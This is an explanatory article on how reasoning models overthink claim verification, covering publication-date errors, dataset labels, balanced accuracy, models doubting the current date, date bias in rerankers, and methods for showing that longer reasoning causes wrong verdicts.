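# Overthinking in reasoning models: why extended analysis of evidence can lead to a wrong verdict

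## How a reasoning model judges a claim against evidence

Researchers who study reasoning models use "overthinking" to mean reasoning beyond what a task needs. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Often the extra reasoning only wastes time and money, but sometimes the model also ends with a worse answer than it would have given earlier.

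Overthinking can occur in claim verification, where a model judges whether evidence supports a statement. Such models help fact-checkers and test whether a machine-written summary or answer agrees with its sources. A model may reach the wrong verdict even when a single sentence of the evidence settles the question. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) describes a model that rejected a supported claim after dwelling on an article's publication date instead of the date of the event.

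### From input to verdict

Here is a constructed example, with an invented bridge.

> **Claim:** The Harwick footbridge opened to walkers in May 2019, two years after construction began.
>
> **Document:** Work on the Harwick footbridge began in May 2017. The mayor cut the ribbon on 11 May 2019, and about 400 residents crossed that afternoon. The bridge cost £3.1 million, against a budget of £2.4 million.

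The model receives all of this, along with instructions, as one block of text. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tried three sets of instructions. The one they adapted from MiniCheck, an earlier verification system, defines a claim as supported only if the document backs everything in it, and requires a single label in reply.

The model then produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the instructions, the document, the claim and whatever the model has written so far. The model first writes a reasoning trace, the text of its intermediate reasoning. For the footbridge, the trace might read: "The claim has two parts, an opening date and a length of construction. Residents crossed on 11 May 2019, so the first part holds. Work began in May 2017, two years earlier, so the second part holds too. The cost has no bearing on either." The model then gives its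 verdict, the label it assigns to the claim, which in this case is "supported".

In their survey *Don't Overthink It*, Yue, Du and colleagues (2025) likewise define a reasoning model's output as a series of reasoning steps followed by a final answer. They note that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model turns back to reconsider. Suppose the footbridge trace had carried on: "Wait, a ribbon-cutting is only a ceremony. The bridge might have opened earlier. The word 'opened' does not appear in the document." The model now produces its verdict from a text that contains those doubts as well as the document, and the verdict may well come out as not supported even though the evidence has not changed.

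Writing out the reasoning can also help a model reach the right verdict. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give a real case in which the claim says water boils at 100C and the document gives the boiling point as 212F. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised verifier, rejected the claim. A model about a seventh of its size, which the researchers had trained to reason before answering, converted the units and accepted it. In its reasoning, the smaller model wrote that 100C "is equivalent to 100F", but corrected the error two sentences later.

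A model's reasoning trace is a good clue to how an error arose, but it is weaker evidence than a record of the computation would be. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) surveys work showing that the final answer can contradict the trace before it, and that the trace can omit a cue that swayed the answer.

### What the labels mean, and where the claims come from

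The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. The second would apply if the document contradicted the claim by dating the ribbon-cutting to October 2019. It would also apply if the document gave no date, which would leave the claim unproven but possibly true.

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 short claims, each labelled "supported," "refuted" or "not enough info" based on evidence from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote the claims, about nine words each, by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and then altering many of them. It can be hard to tell "refuted" from "not enough info." For example, Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose "not enough info" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should not rely on their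 own knowledge of the world.

Other datasets use different labelling rules. For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. They paired each claim with questions and answers, drawn as far as possible from web pages older than the claim. They added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for cases where sources disagree and for claims that are technically true but misleading. They also allow more inference. If a claim puts vaccination in some group at 50% by 1 February, and the evidence shows 33% on 31 January, an annotator may reason that the claim is unlikely. An annotator following the Shakira rule would presumably have to choose "not enough info". How much inference is too much therefore depends on the guideline that produced the label.

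*QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,514 claims about quantities and times, again from fact-checkers, labelled true, false or conflicting. About 58% are false. One is that US families earning $86,000 would see an average tax rise of $794 under a Republican plan. The figure is roughly right for the 8 million households that would pay more, but most households in that income range would not, and the claim is labelled false.

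The remaining two datasets matter most here because they supply the relevant evidence along with the claim, so a wrong verdict cannot come from a failed search.

- WiCE, by Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, checks sentences from Wikipedia against the web articles they cite, which run to about 120 sentences on average. Its labels are supported, partially supported and not supported.
- BioNLI, by Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *BioNLI*, takes the concluding sentence of a biomedical abstract and tests it against the rest of the abstract. A program makes the unsupported versions by nine strategies, for instance by swapping the substance that regulates with the one it regulates.

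Roy Dipta and Ferraro, following earlier practice, reduced WiCE to two labels by counting partially supported claims as unsupported. In WiCE, Kamoi and colleagues split each claim into subclaims, three on average, and call the whole claim supported only if every subclaim is. In their development set, 33.0% of claims are supported, 54.7% partially supported and 12.3% not supported. After the labels are merged, roughly four in five "unsupported" claims have at least some support, and the model has to find the one detail that lacks it. The task rewards fussy reading, so telling a model to be less fussy is not an obvious fix.

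The labels are also not certain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotators reached 0.68 on FEVER and 0.62 on AVeriTeC. On 50 WiCE claims, human judges matched the two-way label 92% of the time. Some of what researchers count as model errors will be disputes about the label.

### Two kinds of error

A false rejection is a supported claim that the model labels as not supported. A false acceptance is an unsupported claim that the model labels as supported. Suppose, in another constructed example, that a model judges 100 claims:

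| | Model's label: supported | Model's label: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Unsupported claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |

There are 6 false rejections among 20 supported claims, a rate of 30%, and 8 false acceptances among 80 unsupported claims, a rate of 10%. Ordinary accuracy is (14 + 72) / 100, or 86%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a model which rejected everything would score 80%. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the accuracy on the two classes:

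balanced accuracy = ½ × (14/20 + 72/80) = ½ × (70% + 90%) = 80%

The model that rejects everything gets 50% on this measure, the same as a coin.

Most verification datasets are lopsided, so the correction is needed. WiCE's test set has 111 supported claims and 247 unsupported ones. (Roy Dipta and Ferraro's table of dataset statistics has the two counts the other way round, but their percentages only work with 111 supported claims: an accuracy of 91.89% is 102 out of 111.)

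Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so it doesn't show which of the two changed. Roy Dipta and Ferraro ran o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on a sample of 150 supported and 150 unsupported BioNLI claims. With the MiniCheck instructions, it made 39 false rejections and 38 false acceptances. With the researchers' own instructions, it made 20 false rejections and 75 false acceptances. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.3%, even though false rejections, the type of error in the publication-date example, fell by about half. Evaluations of any proposed remedy should therefore report accuracy on supported and unsupported claims separately, since a model can always reduce false rejections by accepting more claims of both kinds.

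The most common error also varies with the subject matter. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the mistakes of their one-billion-parameter verifier by type. On general claims, the most common mistake was accepting a claim because its wording resembled the document's. On scientific claims, it was what they call overcautiousness, rejecting a claim because the document did not spell out every component. This accounted for 41.4% of the errors on scientific claims. For example, the verifier rejected a claim about the "1,000 genomes project" because the document did not mention the number of genomes. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a larger model might make different errors.

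### Two meanings of overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" both for wasted effort and for a changed answer. Yue and colleagues include both in one definition, which lists delay, cost and "even degraded answer accuracy". Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut a reasoning trace off after each step and make the model answer from the partial trace. Any reasoning after the first cut that yields the right answer counts as overthinking, which they call verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong.

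In the footbridge example, the model has enough evidence for a verdict once it has matched both dates. Another paragraph confirming them would be verbose overthinking. The doubts about the ribbon-cutting would be harmful overthinking if they changed the verdict from right to wrong. A model that misread the document at the start and never corrected the error would have made an ordinary mistake, however long its trace. Proving harmful overthinking, the subject here, therefore requires showing that the model had reached the right verdict earlier, as well as that a long trace ended in a wrong one.

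Early research on overthinking focused on wasted reasoning. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found a model that worked out 2 plus 3 thirteen times in one response. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. Their main efficiency score could not detect when further reasoning replaced a right answer with a wrong one, because it counts a response as successful if any solution in it is correct, even one the model later abandons. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found the same waste in five more recent models, where 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer.

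### Why the failure needs explaining

Long reasoning usually helps on hard problems. Min and colleagues compared full reasoning with a prompt that made the model skip it. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 83.3% with reasoning and 50.0% without. On MATH-500, an easier set, it scored 94.4% with reasoning and 91.8% without. Reasoning did not improve its score on a set of graduate-level science questions (72.7% with reasoning, 73.7% without).

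Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of reasoning to checking intermediate results, abandoning approaches that fail, setting sub-goals, and working backwards from the target. A model that can do these things gets several attempts at a problem instead of the single attempt a direct answer allows. Hu and colleagues also report, as several studies have found, that accuracy rises as the reasoning gets longer, then peaks and declines.

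Verification may sit near the wrong end of that curve, for two reasons. There is often little for long reasoning to win. When Rao and Callison-Burch classified 24,100 traces from nine verification datasets, WiCE among them, the dominant strategy by a wide margin was to find the relevant passage and match it to the claim. (They had first discarded the roughly one example in five where the model that wrote the traces disagreed with the official label, and those were probably harder than average, so the true share of easy cases is likely somewhat lower.)

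The other reason is more speculative. In mathematics, a check usually gives a definite result, such as whether a number satisfies an equation. Roy Dipta and Ferraro remark that the questions in claim verification are less deterministic. Whether a ribbon-cutting counts as an opening, for example, is a matter of interpretation, and no calculation can resolve the doubt once the model has written it down. Checking and backtracking, which help a model correct its mistakes on competition problems, could then just as easily lead it to abandon correct reasoning.

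## How a publication date can produce a wrong verdict

The publication-date error appears in a comparison Roy Dipta and Ferraro use to illustrate their method, which turns a claim into questions before judging it. The claim comes from WiCE, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web articles they cite, and its correct label is "supported". Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, judged the claim without the questions and rejected it. Roy Dipta and Ferraro write that the model "over-analyzed the evidence". It put unnecessary emphasis on the publication date, 1 February, when the date that mattered was 31 January, the day of the event.

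This is one annotated example, and Roy Dipta and Ferraro give no count of similar errors. They chose it to show their method succeeding where ordinary reasoning failed, so it is weak evidence of how often the error occurs. They report no WiCE scores for Qwen3-32B, only for o4-mini and QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model. Without the questions, QwQ-32B wrongly rejected between 8% and 17% of the supported WiCE claims, depending on the instructions. Those figures do not separate errors about dates from other errors.

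The two dates in the example, 31 January for the event and 1 February for the article, are compatible because news outlets often report an event the day after it happens. But under the two-label version of WiCE, one unsupported detail makes the whole claim unsupported. A model that wrongly finds a mismatch between the dates can therefore reject the claim on that basis alone, even if the evidence supports every other detail.

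### Where the inference goes wrong

Here is another constructed example about the invented bridge.

> **Claim:** The council closed the Harwick footbridge on 14 March 2023.
>
> **Document:** *Published Wednesday 15 March 2023.* Harwick Council closed the footbridge on Tuesday after engineers found cracks in two of its cables. About 61,000 people crossed the bridge in 2022. The council expects to reopen it in June.

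The article gives only a weekday for the closure, so the model has to work out the date. The article came out on a Wednesday, and the previous Tuesday was 14 March, which supports the claim.

A model makes the publication-date error when it compares the claim's date with the article's publication date without first working out when the event happened. Its trace might read, "The article is dated 15 March, but the claim gives 14 March, so the document does not confirm the date." The model has read both dates correctly, but it has treated the date of the report as the date of the event.

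Telling the model to ignore publication dates would not solve the problem, because the model needs the date to identify which Tuesday the article means. Without it, rejecting the claim would be reasonable.

On its own, a publication date sets a limit. If an article reports an event as already past, then

event date ≤ publication date.

The claimed date of 14 March satisfies this. A claim that the council closed the bridge on 20 March would not, and a model could refute it from the publication date alone. Suppose the article had left out the words "on Tuesday". The closure could then have happened on 14 March, but equally on 13 March or the week before. The model would be right to label the 14 March claim not supported, and its trace might look much like the faulty one above. A reader can tell the two traces apart only by checking whether the document fixes the date of the event.

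The same confusion can also make a model accept a false claim. If the claim had put the closure on 15 March, a model that mistook the publication date for the event date would have found a match. Anyone counting date errors would therefore need to check wrongly accepted claims as well as wrongly rejected ones.

### The kinds of date

Even this short article involves several dates, and each one answers a different question.

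| Kind of date | In the example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | Tuesday 14 March 2023 | When the council closed the bridge |
| Publication date | Wednesday 15 March 2023 | Which Tuesday the article means, and the latest day on which the closure can have happened |
| Period covered | 2022 | Which year the 61,000 crossings belong to |
| Expected date | June | What the council planned, but not what it later did |
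| Archive date | The day somebody saved a copy of the page | The latest day on which the article can have appeared |
| Current date | The day on which the model judges the claim | Whether June has already passed |

Some developers make their systems record these dates separately. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) describes a verification step in which a language model extracts an announcement date and an occurrence date for each event, then labels the event as scheduled, contemporaneous, retrospective, predictive or mixed. The footbridge closure would probably count as contemporaneous, because the report followed within a day, while the June reopening would be predictive. A system that stored only one date for the whole article could not make this distinction.

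*LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting from news events, separates truth from timing in another way. In one of its prompts, a fact-checking model must decide whether an event description is accurate and separately report when its latest detail became public. The true-or-false answer must depend only on accuracy, whatever reference date the model receives. Under this rule, the model could give 15 March as the date the footbridge news came out, and that date would be no reason to doubt that the closure happened on 14 March.

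Archive dates can also mislead, and they are often the only dates a dataset supplies. AVeriTeC, the collection of claims from fact-checking organisations, gives the time at which an archive saved each evidence page, which may be long after the page appeared. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) therefore recovered publication dates from web addresses and the pages themselves, obtaining a trustworthy date for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, or about 40%. When a page carried no date, it used the archive time only as the latest possible publication date.

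### When the publication date does matter

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* reports that 419 of the 2,232 pieces of evidence with a trustworthy recovered date (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim they were meant to test. A later page may reveal how a matter turned out or repeat a fact-checker's conclusion, so a model that reads it is no longer working from what people could have known when the claim appeared. This gives the model, or whoever is testing it, good reason to examine the publication date.

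Figures can also go out of date. Suppose someone claims in 2026 that 61,000 people a year use the Harwick footbridge. The 2023 article supports that number only for 2022, and the bridge has since closed for repairs. In AVeriTeC's vaccination example, the 33% figure counted against the claim of 50% because the figure and the claim were dated only a day apart. The same figure from the previous October would be much weaker evidence against the claim.

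A forecast cannot confirm that the event it predicts took place, because it was published beforehand. The footbridge article appeared three months before the planned June reopening, so it would support a claim that the council expected to reopen the bridge then, but not a claim that the bridge did reopen.

A one-day difference can decide the verdict when a claim concerns the order of events. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a real claim that the US politician Adam Schiff described a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president before the White House published its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the White House published the memorandum the day before Schiff described the call. A verifier that looked up each event separately would confirm both and miss that the claim had their order wrong.

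Wang and colleagues built a test set of 30,706 articles to isolate this kind of falsehood. Every event in the articles is real, and an article counts as false only if it puts the events in the wrong order. Some of the true articles use flashbacks, so that a model cannot succeed by assuming that events happened in the order they are mentioned.

The two dates are one day apart in both the Schiff case and the WiCE example. That gap makes the claim false in the Schiff case but makes no difference in the WiCE example. A general instruction to give dates more or less weight would therefore help with one and hurt with the other. The model has to determine what is being claimed about time, and then which date in the document is relevant.

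### When reports of an event are missing

Publication dates can also mislead a model when its documents are too old to mention the event. Kota (2026) gives an example in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, and somebody must later determine whether it did. Kota had three language models do this for 1,189 questions that the US exchange Kalshi had already settled. The models were GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B (though the results tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 nano). For each question, all three received the same search results, up to ten in total, with the publication date of each source.

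One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, so none gave the index's actual value during that period. The search excluded pages that appeared more than a day after the question's resolution date but set no earliest date, so old forecasts could fill the whole list.

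All three models answered no. They correctly reasoned that "forecasts do not count as evidence of an actual crossing", but then treated the lack of any report of a crossing as proof that none had happened.

Missing reports are sometimes good evidence. If a city's newspapers from the day after an alleged earthquake contain nothing about one, the earthquake probably did not happen. How much weight the silence deserves depends on how likely a report would have been in each case:

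odds after = odds before × P(no report | it happened) / P(no report | it did not happen)

For the earthquake, the first probability is tiny and the second is close to 1, so the odds fall sharply. For the S&P question, every source was published before the period in question, so none could have reported a crossing, whether or not one took place. Both probabilities are therefore 1, and the missing report should not change the odds. The three models could have worked this out from the publication dates they had.

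Whether the answer counts as an error depends on the labels available. Ten old forecasts do not establish what the index did later, so the correct label would have been "not supported" in WiCE and "not enough info" in FEVER. Kota's models had to answer yes or no about what happened, and could express doubt only through a confidence score. Kota notes that an automated system from UMA, a service that settles prediction-market questions, can answer "Too Early" when it lacks evidence. The mistake was to conclude that the event did not happen because the sources did not show that it did, and a yes-or-no choice leaves a model little room to say only that the evidence is missing.

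Kota lists a similar case under a different heading. The question was whether the first US budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to the sources, the House version cut about $625 billion and the Senate version over $200 billion more, which implies about $825 billion. All three models found those figures and still answered no, because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. They were wrong again, although their caution is easier to defend here because the question explicitly required the bill to become law. As before, they treated missing confirmation as a negative answer.

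The S&P question is a representative example, but Kota does not count the errors of this type. He describes the pattern as recurring in cryptocurrency and finance questions that depend on exact prices. The three models' vote was wrong on 2 of the 30 finance questions and 22 of the 59 cryptocurrency questions, so the pattern can explain at most 24 of the vote's errors in those categories. Kota also cites a study by Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, in which a single model judged 99.7% of sports questions correctly but only 84.3% of political ones. The Chainlink researchers named reasoning about time as the main obstacle. A political process, unlike a sports fixture, may have no clear end.

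The S&P case provides no evidence of overthinking. The models gave written reasons for their answers, but Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary instruction-following model that does not produce a long reasoning trace first, made the same mistake as the other two.

### When a model doubts today's date

People use a language model for months or years after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A model that assumes it is still 2024 may then receive an article dated 2026. Its reasoning trace might read: "This article is dated two years from now. A genuine article cannot come from the future. It must be fiction or a test, so it cannot support the claim." The model is right that a genuine article cannot come from the future, but it has the wrong current year.

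In early 2026, a user of Google's Gemini 3 Pro published extracts from the model's reasoning traces. When the user asked who leads the US Department of War, the model searched the web and found news from 2026. It treated the dates as warning signs and suggested that the articles were satire or came from an alternate reality. When asked about the vice president, it decided that its search results were almost certainly simulated. Its instructions gave the date as 12 February 2026, and it took this as further evidence of a test.

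The user found that the final answers were still nearly always reasonable. The published traces mostly show verbose overthinking, in which the model used many tokens on an imaginary problem and then answered correctly. None shows the doubt turning a right verdict into a wrong one, but that could happen in claim verification, where the model has to rely on the document.

Stating the date in the instructions is the obvious remedy, but it failed in the Gemini trace. A Stanford University study, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), may help explain why. The researchers measured which year a model treats as current in two ways. They asked it directly, and they gave it unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there" to see whether it continued with a past-tense verb ("was", "were") or with "is", "are" or "will". By trying many years,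 they could find the year at which the model switched from the past tense to the present or future, which is the current year implied by its grammar.

In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the year implied by the models' verb tenses was on average about ten months away from the end of the training data. Dates in a prompt barely changed it. The researchers then trained a version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with the current year in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. They told this version that the year was 1900, 1901 and so on up to 2250. When asked directly, it gave the stated year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% and always implied a year between 2019 and 2030.

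The result was similar in several larger and newer models. Qwen3.5-9B gave the stated year every time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B did best, giving the stated year every time and matching it with its tenses in 53.3% of cases. These scores count only exact matches, so an error of one year counts the same as an error of a century. But the narrow range of years implied by OLMo2-1B's tenses shows that most of its misses were large.

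van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference inside a larger version of OLMo2. The choice of tense depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity at the last token of the year. When the researchers replaced the value there with the value from a sentence about another year, the tense changed to match. They found no comparable location for the directly stated year, since the parts of the model that mattered varied with the wording of the question. In the smaller OLMo2-1B, they could also edit the weights to change either year, but an edit that moved one left the other almost untouched.

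A model can therefore state the correct date while other parts of its behaviour still follow its training data. That would fit the Gemini traces, in which the model quoted the date from its instructions but went on doubting it. This explanation is still a guess, because van Adrichem and colleagues tested short sentence completions, not judgements about documents, and did not test Gemini. None of these studies measured whether models with a larger gap between the two years make more errors in verification.

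### Dates can sway a model that does not reason at length

In the WiCE example, a model wrote a long trace, dwelt on a date and reached the wrong verdict. It is natural to blame the long trace. Yet dates can also affect models that write no reasoning at all, as Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*

Researchers studied reranking, in which a model sorts the passages a search engine has found by their relevance to the query. Seven models each sorted 100 passages for every query in two public test collections, one from 2021 and one from 2022. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, leaving the text otherwise unchanged, and had the models sort the list again. They dated the top-ranked passage 1 January 1926, the second 1 January 1927, and so on to 1 January 2025 for the last.

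After the second sorting, the top ten passages had invented dates that were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years later than those of the previous top ten. The average passage moved between 1.8 and 5.3 places, depending on the model and the collection, and one moved 95 places.

In a second experiment, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then put a 1980 date on the passage the model had preferred and a 2025 date on the other, and asked again.

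| Model | Top ten newer by, in years (2021 collection) | Top ten newer by, in years (2022 collection) | Choices reversed between equally relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.2 | 3.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 1.4 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 4.8 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 8.9% |

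The sorting results probably overstate the effect. Before the second sorting, the top ten passages carried the ten oldest dates. Any passage that then entered the top ten would raise the average year, even if the model had moved it for reasons unrelated to its date. A second sorting without dates would have shown how much the lists shift anyway, but Fang and colleagues did not include one.

The choices between pairs are better evidence, because the model received the same two passages in the same order and only the dates were new. But no version gave both passages the same date, so some of the reversals may have come from adding any text to a close decision. Relevance also differs from truth. A person searching for news may well want the newer of two equally relevant pages, but a newer date does not make a claim about 31 January any more or less true.

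None of the seven models is a reasoning model. The sorting prompt allowed only a ranking as the reply, and the prompt for pairs allowed only a single letter. So any influence the dates had did not depend on a long chain of written reasoning. Qwen3-32B might have rejected the WiCE claim over its publication date even if it had given its verdict in one word.

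## Showing that longer reasoning caused the error

The obvious check on the WiCE example is to have Qwen3-32B judge the claim again with little or no reasoning, but Roy Dipta and Ferraro report no such run. They compared the wrong verdict with one the model reached after receiving a list of questions. The instructions therefore differed as well as the reasoning, and changing the instructions can alter a verdict by itself.

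Hard claims take longer to work through and are easier to get wrong, so long traces and wrong verdicts would occur together even if the extra reasoning did no harm. *ThinknCheck* (2026) sorted the output of a one-billion-parameter claim verifier into ten equal groups by the length of its reasoning. Balanced accuracy was highest in the middle groups. The verifier leaned towards accepting claims when its reasoning was shortest and towards rejecting them when it was longest. Harder claims, which required more evidence, tended to get longer reasoning, so *ThinknCheck* warns against treating length as the cause, even though the pattern looks like overthinking.

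Token limits can produce the same pattern. A model that reaches the limit before settling on an answer produces a very long trace and usually a wrong answer. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), responses close to a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but longer responses also did worse among those that finished well within the limit. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, estimated the limit's effect on problems from MATH-500. For a small DeepSeek model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens of reasoning. Comparing only problems of the same official difficulty removed about 8% of that decline. Leaving out the 41% of traces that hit the limit reduced the decline to 2.4 points. The official levels are crude, so difficulty may still explain some of the remaining decline.

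Researchers have four ways to get closer to the cause.

| Test | What researchers do | What can still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long samples | Collect many answers to one question and compare the shortest with the longest | An early mistake may be what made a trace long |
| Reasoning budgets | Run the same questions with different limits on reasoning | Answers that improve can hide answers that get worse |
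| Checkpoints | Cut one trace at several points and make the model answer at each | The forced answer may be a lucky guess, or a product of the forcing |
| One changed detail | Edit the suspect detail and leave the rest of the input alone | The detail may matter just as much without any reasoning |

### Short and long answers to the same question

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a short trace on one run and a long one on the next. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) collected 20 answers per question from each of four reasoning models, using questions from three mathematics competitions and GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the mathematics questions, QwQ-32B, which Roy Dipta and Ferraro also tested on WiCE, averaged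 71.1% with its shortest answer to each question, 68.9% with a random answer and 56.7% with the longest. These figures exclude answers that never finished within the token limit.

The comparison rules out differences between questions, but an early mistake could still explain the result. If a model misreads a problem in its second line, it may run into contradictions, backtrack several times and give a wrong answer. The misreading would then have caused both the length and the error, and stopping the model sooner would not have helped. Hassid and colleagues found fewer backtracks in the shorter traces, which fits this explanation. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), models also tended to state lower confidence after longer reasoning, as one would expect if they were struggling.

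QwQ-32B's results fit that explanation fairly well. In mathematics, its shortest answers were 2.2 points better than randomly chosen ones and its longest were 12.2 points worse, so most of the gap between them came from unusually long traces. But overthinking could produce the same pattern, and the results differed between models. The shortest answers from Nvidia's LN-Super-49B beat its randomly chosen ones by 15.7 points.

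The method is better at showing that long reasoning was unnecessary than that it caused errors. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that, for every model and dataset tested, the shortest sampled answer was correct on more than 60% of questions. The model did not need its longer traces on those questions, but this does not establish whether they also did harm.

### Different reasoning budgets

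A reasoning budget lets the researcher set how much the model may write, so length no longer depends on the question's difficulty. If the model assesses the same claims with a budget of 500 tokens in one run and 4,000 in another, and is reliably less accurate with 4,000, that is good evidence that the larger budget lowered its accuracy. Researchers have used this design to look for inverse scaling, including on prompts that contain irrelevant details.

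The comparison must include every question at every budget. Many published curves instead show accuracy at, say, 3,000 tokens only for the traces still running at that point. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with four traces, three of which have the right answer. When two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

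They separate the two effects with an identity:

change in accuracy among running traces = change in the answers of traces that keep running + change in which traces are running

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but those that stopped had mostly been right, and losing them lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. Zhou and colleagues repeated the calculation in ten other configurations of model, problem set, numerical precision and token limit. Traces that kept running improved on average in all ten, though with a 16,384-token limit the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a decline. A fall in accuracy among running traces is therefore poor evidence that reasoning damages answers.

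Even a properly run budget experiment measures only the net effect. If a larger budget corrects six verdicts in a hundred but makes four correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by two points, and that figure doesn't show the four cases of harmful overthinking. Finding them requires comparing the verdicts on each claim across budgets.

### Forcing answers along one trace

Caldarella and colleagues follow a single trace from beginning to end. Their method has five steps.

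1. The model answers a question in its usual way, and the researchers save the whole trace.
2. They split the trace into steps at its line breaks.
3. They return the question to the model with none of the trace, then with the first step, then with the first two, and so on. Each time they append "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box, which the model fills in.
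4. A separate, smaller model extracts the answer, and the researchers compare it with the benchmark's.
5. They find the earliest checkpoint with the right answer and check whether the full trace still ends in it.

When the method is applied to the Harwick closure, the model might answer "supported" before any reasoning and again after working out that Tuesday was 14 March. If the model then kept reasoning about the publication date and ended with "not supported", the method would classify the trace as harmful.

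Zhou and colleagues use the same idea with checkpoints further apart. Every 512 tokens, they copy the trace to a separate branch, close the reasoning section there and ask for an answer, while the original trace continues. The two studies' rates differ widely.

| | Caldarella and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Six sets of questions about images; GPQA and the 2025 AIME for text | Harder problems from MATH-500 |
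| Models | Five that handle images; Qwen3 and InternS1 for text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B and 7B |
| Sample | About 1,000 questions per set on average | 367 problems (1.5B) and 262 (7B), one trace each |
| Checkpoints | Before any reasoning and after every step | Every 512 tokens, up to 4,096 |
| Harmful if | Right at any checkpoint, wrong at the end | Right at a checkpoint by 2,048 tokens, wrong at the end |
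| Harmful cases | About 10% on average for images; 20.3% to 33.3% for text | 10 of 367 (2.7%) and 9 of 262 (3.4%) |

The highest rate, 33.3%, comes from the AIME and should carry little weight, because the competition has only 30 problems and the reported figures don't quite fit that number. Qwen3's final accuracy of 58.3% would be 17.5 problems, so the researchers must have dropped some problems or run some more than once.

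On GPQA, Qwen3 ended with the wrong answer 44.2% of the time, and half of those traces had given the right one at some checkpoint. But GPQA is multiple choice, and an answer forced before the model has done any work may be a guess. With four options, a model that guessed afresh at each of ten checkpoints would hit the right answer at least once with probability

1 − (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

Real forced answers vary far less than that, so the true effect must be much smaller. Caldarella and colleagues also point out that harmful overthinking was less common on multiple-choice questions (11%) than on open-answer questions (24%), whereas guessing would produce the opposite pattern. But the two formats contained different questions, so the comparison does not rule out guessing.

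Guessing would be a bigger problem in claim verification. With only two labels, a model whose forced verdict changes even once must have given the right verdict at some point. Every wrong verdict that followed a change would count as harmful overthinking, even if the model had merely wavered. A stricter rule would require the right verdict at several checkpoints in a row. When Zhou and colleagues required two, their harmful cases fell from 10 to 8 in the smaller model and from 9 to 3 in the larger.

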